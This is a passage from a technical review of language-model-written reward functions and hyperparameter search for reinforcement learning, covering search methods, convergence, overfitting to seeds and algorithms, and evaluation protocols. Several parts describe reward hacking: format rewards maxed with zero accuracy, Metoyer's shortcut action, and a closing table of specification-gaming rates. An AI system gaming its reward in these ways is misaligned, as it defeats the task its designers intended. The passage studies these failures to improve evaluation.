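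A trial took 0.59 hours on average, compared with 8.8 hours for random search on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Every search method had 48 hours. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions.

| Model | Recommended settings | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.8% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |

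The method depends on the small model ranking settings in the same order as the large one. Chen and colleagues checked this with only five configurations and found a rank correlation of 0.90, which means one neighbouring pair swapped places. They also found that the learning rate mattered most and transferred less well than settings with little effect. Rates above 0.000005 could look good on the small model and then cause overfitting on the large one. A sensible precaution is to take the other settings from the small model and try two or three learning rates on the large one.

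No study has compared JF-HPO with LLMZero on the same tasks. The 14-point gain on LLaMA suggests that JF-HPO is easier to justify when the recommended settings are untested on a new model. LLMZero's approach is more useful when a run starts well and then stalls or drifts, because a fixed configuration can't be changed when that happens.

A language model can also adjust a single run as it trains, without branches. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) has GPT-5.4 read the metrics at regular intervals and lets it change certain settings or return to an earlier checkpoint. A program enforces a range for each setting and a maximum change per decision, which limits the damage from one bad decision. On a simulated robot-reaching task with deliberately bad settings, the method raised safe success from 41% to 71% when the policy explored too little, and from 12% to 76% when its settings were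 too aggressive, averaged over three seeds. Rao and Advani haven't tested it on reinforcement learning for language models, where a bad setting is usually much harder to recognise.

### Rewards that a model writes for training another model

LLMZero's pipeline also writes a reward function for each dataset before the search begins. The coding agent in the same study is instructed to examine the data, write a function that scores an answer, and test it on a sample before training. Three of the four tasks count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so for those tasks the function probably mainly has to find the final answer in the text and compare it with the reference.

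This is a much smaller role than the designer model has in Eureka. For each task, Fang and colleagues used one fixed reward with every method, so their results don't show whether that reward was better or worse than one a person would write. No model revised the reward in response to training results.

Even a simple answer checker can spoil a run. Verma describes runs in which the reward for correct formatting reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. Sometimes the model had learned only the format. In other cases, the checker couldn't parse the notation of the answers, so correct ones received no reward. His remedies are to reward formatting only when the answer is correct and to use a checker that parses mathematical notation instead of matching text. Before training, it takes only a few minutes to test the reward function on one correct answer written as 1/2, 0.5 and a LaTeX fraction,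 and on a wrong answer with correct formatting.

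## Whether repeated revision converges

A search loop can converge in three senses. The best task score can stop rising, the reward code can stop changing, or the reward can approach a correct one. Each can happen without the others. For example, a search can be stuck at 40% success while its code still changes every round, and two different rewards can train equally good policies.

Nothing makes the reward code converge, because the designer model is prompted for an improved version in every round and its answers vary. Only the stored best reward function stops changing, once no new candidate beats it. Later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, but a small edit can have a large effect, as it did with the kettle reward.

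### What a best-so-far curve shows

Ma and colleagues plotted the average performance of the best reward Eureka had found after each round. The curve rose steadily, and they called the evolutionary search "indispensable". But Eureka replaces its stored reward only when a new one scores higher, so the curve can't fall, and it would rise even if the designer model ignored all feedback.

If each round draws eight new rewards without using earlier results, and their scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected best score after n candidates is n/(n + 1).

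| Round | Candidates so far | Expected best score | Chance that this round sets a new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.889 | – |
| 2 | 16 | 0.941 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.960 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.970 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.976 | 1/5 |

Nothing has been learned, yet the curve climbs and then flattens as it would if learning had converged. The values in the last column are the same for any distribution of scores without ties. To show that revision helps, a study has to compare it with the same number of first attempts. Ma and colleagues made this comparison only for 32 candidates, and revision did better.

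The curve is also guaranteed not to fall only if it plots the score that the search uses to choose candidates. If a judge model chooses them, the benchmark score can drop from one round to the next. CARD doesn't rank its rewards, so its final reward can be worse than its first.

### What can be proved

None of the loops described so far comes with a proof that it will reach a good reward. Such a proof would need an assumption about how likely the designer model is to improve on what it is shown, and there is no obvious basis for that assumption. Hazra and colleagues state that the best policy REvolve finds is not necessarily optimal.

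A guarantee exists for the smaller problem of choosing among rewards that have already been written. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives each of K candidate rewards its own policy and keeps an estimate of how far each candidate has fallen short so far. At every step, the algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, trains its policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, and measures the task score. If a candidate does worse than its estimate allows, the algorithm doubles a coefficient in the estimate, so that candidate gets less training from then on.

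A policy's regret is the gap between its task score and that of the optimal policy. With high probability, the total regret of each candidate is at most

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) ln(K ln T / δ)).

Here n is the number of times the algorithm has picked the best candidate, T is the total number of picks, c is a constant, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The coefficient d measures how far the best candidate falls short. If d stays constant, quadrupling the number of picks roughly doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret. If the agent can't learn the task even with the best candidate, d keeps growing and the bound isn't useful. The guarantee is therefore that the result will be comparable to training with the best candidate alone, however good or bad that candidate is.

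The proof also assumes that one candidate stays ahead of all the others throughout training and that its average score keeps rising. A reward that leads to slow learning at first but the best results by the end violates this assumption.

The method still worked well in practice. At the largest budget, equal to 15 normal training runs, it reached a task score 56% higher than training every candidate to the end did. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 replace the candidates from time to time, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

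### Six methods with the same budget

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) provides the most careful evidence on whole loops. It compares Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R⋆, CARD and RDA on 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learning algorithm within each benchmark. Except for CARD, each search produced eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds and trained 40 policies. Each policy trained for a million steps on most tasks and 20 million on Assistax. CARD produced one candidate per round, trained four policies, and ran only on the first two benchmarks in the table.

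| Benchmark | Tasks | Searches per method and task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | 10 | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Gym MuJoCo | 5 | 10 | Distance travelled, time balanced or final distance from a target |
| Assistax | 4 | 5 | Share of steps with the tool in place and suitable contact force |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | 5 | Forward speed, up to 1 metre per second |

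REvolve was the strongest on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. Among the other methods, none was consistently better than another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than would be expected with only about a tenth of the training steps.

This ranking conflicts with earlier ones. REvolve was close to Eureka in RF-Agent's comparison and well behind it in ARBO's. The new comparison has many more repeated searches than either earlier one, but it changed the methods to fit the shared budget. REvolve, for example, ran with three islands instead of 13, because eight candidates would have left most islands with a single member. The result is good evidence of how these methods compare at 40 training runs with a strong designer model, but weaker evidence of how they compare in their original settings.

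All the methods had diminishing returns in later rounds. BIRD attributes this to later rounds mainly adjusting coefficients. That may well be part of the reason, but gains also flatten in the table of random draws, and many Meta-World searches had little room left to improve. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to stop the search, but they don't show that it has found the best reward available.

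### Do the rewards approach the reference?

Checking whether repeated revision brings a reward closer to a correct one requires a way to measure the distance between two rewards. Comparing their values directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the values without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both changes.

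EPIC first removes any shaping. For a move from state s to state s' by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount. The first term falls, the average reward for leaving s falls equally, and subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The potential of s' cancels in a similar way.

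EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Suppose the adjusted reference reward gives four moves the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A candidate that gives them 5, 7, 9 and 11 has a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A candidate that swaps the middle two, to give 0, 2, 1 and 3, has a correlation of 0.8 and a distance of about 0.32. A candidate uncorrelated with the reference has a distance of about 0.71.

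The BIRD study measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward for Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method, with ten searches per task. In the first round, these rewards were already much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 (a correlation of 0.92) for Eureka, RDA and CARD, about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method, and 0.65 for random rewards. On four MuJoCo tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45 for the four methods and 0.74 for random rewards.

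Further rounds mostly didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, every method's average distance rose slightly over the five rounds, by at most 0.06. Among the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40 tests, so the single fall is weak evidence of convergence, but the ten rises suggest that some searches do move away from the reference. On MuJoCo, the rewards from Eureka and RDA also moved away, those from Gran Turismo stayed at about the same distance, and only those from CARD moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been little better than chance.

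Closeness to the reference also did not predict which rewards worked. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached about 0.4, positive or negative, on individual tasks. This is not very surprising, because EPIC compares the behavior that two rewards encourage, not how easy they are to learn from. It deliberately ignores shaping, which can determine whether a policy learns anything within a million steps.

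Gleave and colleagues did prove that a small distance limits how much return is lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward. K is at least 1, and it grows when the sampled moves under-represent those that the two best policies make. At a distance of 0.2, this limit is already larger than the greatest possible difference between two such policies, so it rules nothing out. In addition, the BIRD study sampled its moves from competent policies. A candidate reward might agree with the reference on all of those moves and still pay a high reward for some strange behaviour that no competent policy shows. *STARC* (2023), which proposes an alternative family of distances, goes further and argues that EPIC gives no bound at all on worst-case regret as that paper defines it.

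Eureka's 2023 results look different, but they come from other tasks and a different measure of similarity. Most of its rewards were only weakly correlated with the expert rewards they outperformed, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the expert rewards and did much better than them. Meta-World's public reward code may also have been in the newer designer model's training data, which would help explain why that model's first attempts came so close to the reference reward. Both studies show that a search can improve the policy without recovering the reward a person wrote. The reference reward is only one workable answer, so a loop that moves away from it has not necessarily gone wrong.

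### Many candidates or many rounds

With a fixed number of training runs, a designer can write many rewards at once or revise a few repeatedly. The BIRD study compared these approaches using Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks. It divided a total of 16 candidates in different ways, from a single round of 16, which uses no feedback, to 16 rounds of one.

The arrangement made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking and placing an object), a single round did worst and more rounds did better. Feedback therefore helped mainly where the first attempts had not solved the task. Pushing an object was an exception, as it was also unsolved but showed the opposite trend, though within the variation between seeds.

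With 80 candidates in total, feedback no longer showed an advantage on average. Ten rounds of eight and a single round of 80 each scored about 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the three hardest tasks in that test, they led by 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. Starting with 40 candidates and shrinking to five did about as well as starting with five and growing to 40. A large enough first round can apparently make up for a lack of feedback on these tasks, and it finishes sooner if enough machines are available to train all the candidates at once.

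These results narrow Eureka's claim without contradicting the measurements behind it. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 on tasks where the first rewards were, on average, worse than the expert's, so there was much more to gain from revision. Several small rounds beat fewer large ones in R2E's tests, which also used tasks that the first round left unsolved. Revision is useful on hard tasks with few training runs, but it is unnecessary on most Meta-World tasks with a 2026 designer model.

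In the main experiments of *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, up to three revisions raised success on KeyCorridor, a grid world with a locked door, from 31% to 87%. But the revising model had also received advice about common failures that the single-attempt model had not. The researchers then compared the two methods again with the same advice and environment description for both, using three designer models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Using four calls to the designer model to write a population of rewards was also competitive with revision, given the same number of training episodes. Much of the apparent benefit of learning from results therefore probably came from better instructions.

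The same pattern appears outside reward design. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. One method sampled programs independently and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the language model a random selection of earlier programs that had run, without favouring the good ones, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could easily change. Rewriting one problem to allow a larger class of solutions improved the result more than changing the search method did, and all three methods then found the same better answer. Similarly, new observations helped far more than new rewards in LIMEN's grid worlds.

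### Thirty design choices tested one at a time

The BIRD researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied. They used six Meta-World tasks and three MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds for each combination. To pool the tasks, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

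- **Using the peak checkpoint.** The search evaluates the checkpoint that earned the highest return under the candidate's own reward, instead of the last one. This protects a good reward from a policy that got worse late in training, and it doesn't require a task score.
- **Summarising the feedback.** The designer model gets the results in condensed form.
- **Ranking by task success.** The search uses the success rate as the candidate's score.
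- **Keeping four turns of history.** The designer model sees the last four turns of its conversation when it writes the next reward.

Most of the more elaborate ideas showed no clear benefit, including islands, a population of 16 survivors, starting from the best earlier policy, tips on reward engineering, and repeated judging. Because islands didn't clearly help, REvolve's lead remains unexplained. REvolve also keeps an archive of past rewards and shows the designer model a short Python summary of the environment, so its lead may come from one of these or from the combination.

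Putting the environment's source code in the prompt and reporting how each reward component changed are both central to Eureka, but neither showed a clear benefit in the newer study. Eureka did clearly worse without the component curves in 2023, but the losses were largest on tasks with many variables, such as those with robot hands, and the lack of such tasks in the newer study could explain the difference. A stronger designer model may also infer from the code and the score what GPT-4 needed the curves to learn. The source code may have added little because the benchmarks are public and the model may already know them. The study did not vary the designer model, so its results can't separate these explanations.

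The test was also better at finding large, general effects than small or specialised ones. Existing methods already nearly solved three of its six Meta-World tasks, which left little room for any choice to improve results. With 30 intervals at the 95% level, one or two would exclude zero by chance, so one of the four successes could be luck. Component feedback can reasonably be left out when the prompt is getting too long, but it takes almost no effort to log and is still worth including for a task with a complicated robot.

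### The ERA recipes

To find out whether simple choices add up, the BIRD researchers started from RDA and tried 24 modified versions on four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not solved. The final version, ERA-U, makes five additions:

1. The designer model describes its idea for the reward before writing the code.
2. The search uses each policy's peak checkpoint.
3. The judge gives a continuous score instead of choosing between 0, 0.5 and 1.
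4. The judge sees the simulator's states as well as the images.
5. A new reward replaces the stored one only if it scores higher.

ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by the success rate on Meta-World, instead of by the judge's rating.

On the four development tasks, ERA-U scored 0.21 higher than RDA (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). That difference is probably too high, because the researchers used results on these tasks to decide which changes to keep. The comparison on all 21 tasks is more convincing. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve, and excluding the seven tasks that had played any part in development did not change the order. Older methods still had the best average on 7 of the 20 tasks left after excluding one that every method solved.

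It is harder to tell which additions matter. To save computation, most of the 24 versions trained only 24 to 30 policies per search. The version just before ERA-U was one of these and scored only 0.01 higher than RDA. ERA-U added the peak checkpoint, turned off early stopping and trained all 40 policies, so the checkpoint alone may not explain the jump to 0.21. The peak checkpoint is still the first addition to try, since it also helped in the separate test of 30 choices and requires only saved copies of the policy.

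### When to stop or restart

Most published searches stop after a fixed number of rounds. REvolve can also stop early if a policy matches a human driver's score, and the method in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* stops revising once a short trial run reaches a set success rate. Zhang and colleagues instead restart the search, replacing the whole set of candidate rewards when one has received a full training run or all of them have fallen too far behind an earlier best. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one, and the rest are written from scratch so that the search doesn't overfit to a poor early reward.

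These results suggest the following rule.

1. Before the search, choose a target score, a maximum budget and the smallest improvement worth paying for. Train one reward with several seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.
2. Write 8 to 16 independent rewards. If the best one reaches the target when retrained with new seeds, stop.
3. Otherwise, revise the best reward for as long as each round brings an improvement that is worth paying for and larger than the variation between seeds.
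4. After two rounds without such an improvement, write half of the next round from scratch.
5. If that round doesn't help either, stop changing the reward and check the observations, the hyperparameters and the task score.

The two-round threshold in step 4 is a judgment call, since none of these studies compared stopping rules. If each round were an independent random draw, the second and third would both fail to beat the first a third of the time. Two flat rounds therefore don't prove that no better reward exists, though they are a reason to stop building on a single parent.

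Generating new rewards helps most when differences between rewards cause most of the variation in results. In one of the grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 between training runs with the same reward. On the continuous-control tasks, more of the variation came from training or remained unexplained. On such tasks, a round with no improvement may still contain a good reward that had an unlucky training run, so it makes sense to retrain the top two or three candidates with new seeds before generating more rewards.

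## Overfitting to the seed, the algorithm and the score

A search selects the reward that performs best with one random seed, one learning algorithm with one set of hyperparameters, and one way of scoring the policy. If any of these changes, a different reward might perform best. A search that tries 80 candidates under fixed conditions has many chances to find a reward that works well under those conditions but few others.

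Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave this problem a definition modelled on overfitting in supervised learning. They call an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment a learning context. A reward r₁ is overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse there but better across a wider range of contexts, D:

score(r₁, D₁) > score(r₂, D₁), but score(r₁, D) < score(r₂, D).

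Suppose policies trained with reward r₁ have an average success rate of 90% with PPO and 10% with each of two other algorithms, while policies trained with r₂ average 80% with PPO and 70% and 60% with the other two. Then r₁ is better with PPO, but its average over the three algorithms is 37%, compared with 70% for r₂. For someone who will only use PPO with the same settings, r₁ is still the better choice. The overfitting matters when they change the algorithm or the settings, or when they claim that r₁ is a better reward in general.

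### The same rewards in different setups

Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. The task score is again the number of steps without hunger, and each reward function again assigns one value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each value can be one of nine numbers, which gives 6,561 possible reward functions. They dropped those that assign at least as high a value to being hungry but not thirsty as to being fed, which left 5,196.

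They trained ten agents with each reward in each setup, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then ranked the rewards by task score and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A τ of 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Setups compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
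|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.1 means that 55% of pairs of rewards rank in the same order under both setups, compared with 50% by chance. One reward was 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it were fed for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but for about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

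The comparison of algorithms used fewer rewards because the other three algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN, train neural networks, which takes minutes per agent. PPO and A2C are similar algorithms, which may explain why their rankings agreed most closely. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the task score alone.

Noise probably makes these correlations look lower than they are, because random errors push τ towards zero. In its first ten runs per algorithm, one reward gave an average of 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. Another 30 runs gave averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap is real, but the first runs exaggerated it. Comparing two batches of runs from the same setup would show how much noise lowers τ, but the published table compares only different setups.

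### Thirty people designing a reward

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the same task. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers then retrained agents with all of these rewards, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a participant as having overfit if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by a wide margin with at least one of the three algorithms.

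Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfit their reward by this measure. One participant discarded a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept them fed for 1,031. This test is looser than the formal definition because it doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better in the participant's own setup, and it gives each discarded reward three chances to beat the submitted one. It shows that people often discard rewards that would work well elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often they do so because they have tuned too closely to one algorithm.

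Many participants also made a more basic mistake: their rewards did not encode the task, so even a policy that was optimal for the reward would get too low a task score. This happened with 53% of the 30 submitted rewards when food and water were in opposite corners, but only 17% when they were in adjacent corners. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was good in itself and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

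The 92% figure for trial and error that Eureka cites also comes from this paper, from a separate survey of 24 experts about their most recent reward function.

All of this evidence comes from people working on a very small task, so the percentages can't be applied to designer models, which may make the drinking mistake more or less often than students do. But whoever writes the candidates, a search that keeps the highest scorer under one algorithm will tend to keep rewards that suit that algorithm. A designer model's search typically compares dozens of candidates, while these participants compared about four.

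Some indirect evidence suggests that the learning algorithm matters for generated rewards too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses PPO with default settings on Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. A reward that beats the others in a search with PPO might therefore have no advantage with a stronger algorithm.

Rewards for language models can be tied more literally to their setup. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 50 candidate rewards after 500 steps of GRPO each, with everything else fixed. The reward code checks for particular tags and a numeric final answer, so it needs rewriting for any other format. The paper does not show how the rewards would perform with another benchmark, base model or optimizer, or whether their ranking would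 hold after 2,000 steps.

### Hyperparameters that suit the tuning seeds

Hyperparameters can overfit in the same way. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing up to a target height. The score is roughly the number of steps this takes, so lower is better. They compared the best settings' score on the tuning seeds with their score on ten new seeds, averaged over five searches.

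| Method | Seeds per setting during tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |

DEHB, the optimizer that Dierkes and colleagues used for joint tuning, had the best results on the tuning seeds but did more than four times worse on new ones. Random search found settings that did slightly worse on the tuning seeds but worsened much less on new ones. Tuning on three seeds instead of one nearly closed random search's gap between tuning and new seeds, but using five did not narrow it further. With DEHB, tuning on more seeds made the results on new seeds worse. A few lucky runs can't fully explain this, because averaging over more seeds should have narrowed the gap. Eimer and colleagues suggest that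 evaluating each setting on many seeds makes the search harder.

In larger tests on simulated robots and video games, automatic tuning with DEHB still ranked ahead of hand-tuned settings on average, even on new seeds. It used at most 64 training runs, while the hand-tuned settings for the games took 810. But even in these tests, scores on the tuning seeds were often poor predictors of scores on new ones.

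A newer paper, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied policies that learn from fixed datasets instead of their own attempts. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. If this also holds for policies that learn by acting, one seed is usually enough to reject a bad setting but not to choose between two good ones.

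### How much luck a search can add

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a search tries 80 candidate rewards that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 0.50. Each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Testing a policy on only 25 episodes is enough to produce that much noise, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest of 80 scores lies about 2.43 standard deviations above the average:

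0.50 + 2.43 × 0.10 ≈ 0.74.

The search appears to have found a reward that is 24 percentage points better than the rest, although no such reward exists. Training every candidate with five seeds divides the noise by √5, which lowers the expected best score to about 0.61 but takes five times as much compute. Using the extra runs only on the top-scoring candidates, and ignoring their original scores, takes much less.

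| Procedure | Training runs | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for each of 80 candidates | 80 | 0.74 |
| Five seeds for each of 80 candidates | 400 | 0.61 |
| One seed each, then five new seeds for each of the top five | 105 | 0.55 |
| One seed each, then five new seeds for the winner only | 85 | 0.50 |
| Best of five searches, each with 80 candidates and one seed | 400 | 0.80 |

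Only the fourth procedure gives an unbiased score, because nobody chooses among the new results. The third still overstates the winner's score slightly, but it is better at finding a good reward when the candidates really differ.

In practice, the candidates' true success rates usually differ, so picking the highest score tends to find a better candidate but still overstates how good it is. If the true rates also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected best score is 0.84 and the winner's expected true rate is 0.67. About half of the winner's apparent lead disappears on retraining, but it is still much better than an average candidate. The overstatement is negligible where rewards differ greatly and training is very repeatable, as in one of the grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

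The right test also depends on whether someone wants to keep the policy or the reward. A policy that benefited from a lucky training seed is still a good policy, and testing the saved copy on new episodes gives a fair estimate of its success rate. Testing the reward requires new training runs with different seeds, because the same reward may produce a worse policy without the lucky seed.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched without a language model over rewards with twelve adjustable numbers on two grid-world tasks. CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 candidates, with three seeds per task, and scored them by average success rate over the whole of training. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task.

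On new seeds, the three CMA-ES finalists fell from 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 to 0.59, 0.60 and 0.50, while the random-search finalists rose from 0.61, 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.63, 0.63 and 0.62. Every CMA-ES finalist had originally scored above every random-search finalist, and the new seeds reversed this order. Lucky original scores could explain the falls but not the rises. The two groups used different new seeds, so one set may have been easier. Metoyer did not test either explanation. Either way, anyone who trusted the search scores would have been wrong about which finalists were better on those tasks.

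### An evaluation protocol

Eimer and colleagues recommend a procedure for tuning hyperparameters that also adapts well to searching over rewards. The version below adds checks for the other kinds of overfitting.

1. **Reserve the test conditions first.** Before the search, set aside seeds that it will never use, along with a variant of the task and a second measure of success. Write down how the winner will be chosen. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the first part simply by adding 100,000 to every seed number used in its 200 tuning trials.
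2. **Retrain the leaders.** Train the top few candidates with new seeds and choose the winner from these results alone.
3. **Retrain the winner.** Use a third set of seeds for the score that goes into the report.
4. **Change the task or the measure.** Move the objects, vary the physics or measure something that the search ignored, such as contact force. If an exploit seems likely, include a variant that allows it.
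5. **Change the learning algorithm.** If a second algorithm is too expensive, try another discount factor or learning rate.
6. **Treat the baselines equally.** Give them the same number of training runs, the same chance to pick a winner and the same test seeds.
7. **Count every search.** Report failed and abandoned searches as well as the successful one, with the total number of training runs.

The extra computation is moderate. After a search of 80 runs, retraining the top five candidates with five seeds each takes 25 more. Comparing the winner with a reference reward in three settings (the original conditions, a task variant and a second algorithm) takes another 30, with five seeds per reward in each setting. The total is 135 runs, about a third of the 400 needed to give every candidate five seeds.

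Metoyer's results show why the fourth step is worth doing. On the two tasks used in the search, the reward chosen by CMA-ES and the one chosen by random search showed no clear difference over 20 further seeds. On a third task, not used in the search, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.46 and the random-search reward scored 0.30. Metoyer also gave agents an action that let them collect most of the CMA-ES reward without doing the task. On one of the original tasks, this lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.14. The search could not have selected against this exploit, because the action did not exist during the search.

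Equal treatment matters most when the aim is to rank methods. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 supervised models to measure the harm of tuning directly on the test data. Tuning all the models this way raised accuracy slightly, usually by less than the variation between runs, and hardly changed the rankings. But when they gave only one model at a time this advantage, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor.

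The same reasoning suggests that the scores from a set of reward searches could all be inflated and still rank the searches in roughly the right order. It doesn't justify comparing the best of 80 generated rewards with a reference reward trained once. Fregonara and colleagues also used only random search with 30 settings, and they warn that methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more. Designer models learn from earlier results, and reinforcement learning is usually noisier as well.

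### How published systems measure up

Several published systems train again with the winning reward or keep separate test data. Eureka trained five new policies with its final reward, and MLREF did the same with much longer training. LLMZero chose its models on validation questions and reported their scores on separate test questions. MLREF's tests show why such checks matter for generated rewards. When the full method generated the rewards, the one with the highest search score was still the best after retraining on three tasks. Versions of MLREF with a part removed often produced rewards that scored well in the search but did worse after retraining.

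The BIRD study averages over all its searches instead of reporting the best one, and its ranking of methods held when the development tasks were excluded. Its main results give the score of the policy that each search would return. Unless that score is measured on new test episodes, it may slightly favour methods that choose the policy by its benchmark score over those that rely on a judge model.

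The check that studies most often omit is testing the reward with a second learning algorithm. Eureka, MLREF and Metoyer all evaluated their final rewards with PPO, the algorithm used in the search, and the BIRD study uses one algorithm per benchmark. These studies can show that a reward works in a given setup, but not that it would rank as highly in another. That is enough for an engineer who wants one working policy, but anyone who plans to reuse a published reward with a different algorithm would need to test it again.

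Reporting the best of several searches is legitimate if the reported number of runs includes all of them. MLREF's three searches took 81 runs in total, about the same as the 80 allowed for the methods it was compared with, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the best of several searches can make a method look far more reliable than it is. If each search has a 40% chance of success, as LIMEN's results on its hardest grid world suggest, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

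*Position* (2026), a paper on the use of simulators in research, points out that researchers tuning hyperparameters normally keep the best settings and discard the other trials. A robot that has to learn in the real world can't disregard its failed trials, because each one takes time and may cause damage.

The choice of benchmark tasks can also affect which method wins a comparison. When the JumpStart study compared its algorithms on random subsets of 57 continuous-control datasets, subsets of 10 to 15 produced a different winner from the full collection about 20% to 25% of the time, and subsets of 25 did so about 10% of the time. Several comparisons between reward-search methods use only seven Isaac Gym tasks, so a new method's lead may depend on which tasks its developers chose. In MLREF's case, the cabinet task alone decided whether it came out ahead of Eureka.

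## Characteristic failures and how they show

Some failures are common enough to count. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) classified rewards that Eureka and URDP generated for 20 simulated tasks with a pair of five-fingered hands. URDP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses a language model to write the structure of the reward and Bayesian optimization to set its numbers.

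| Failure | Training curves | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization collapse | Reward and success rate both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Specification gaming | Reward is high, but the policy fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

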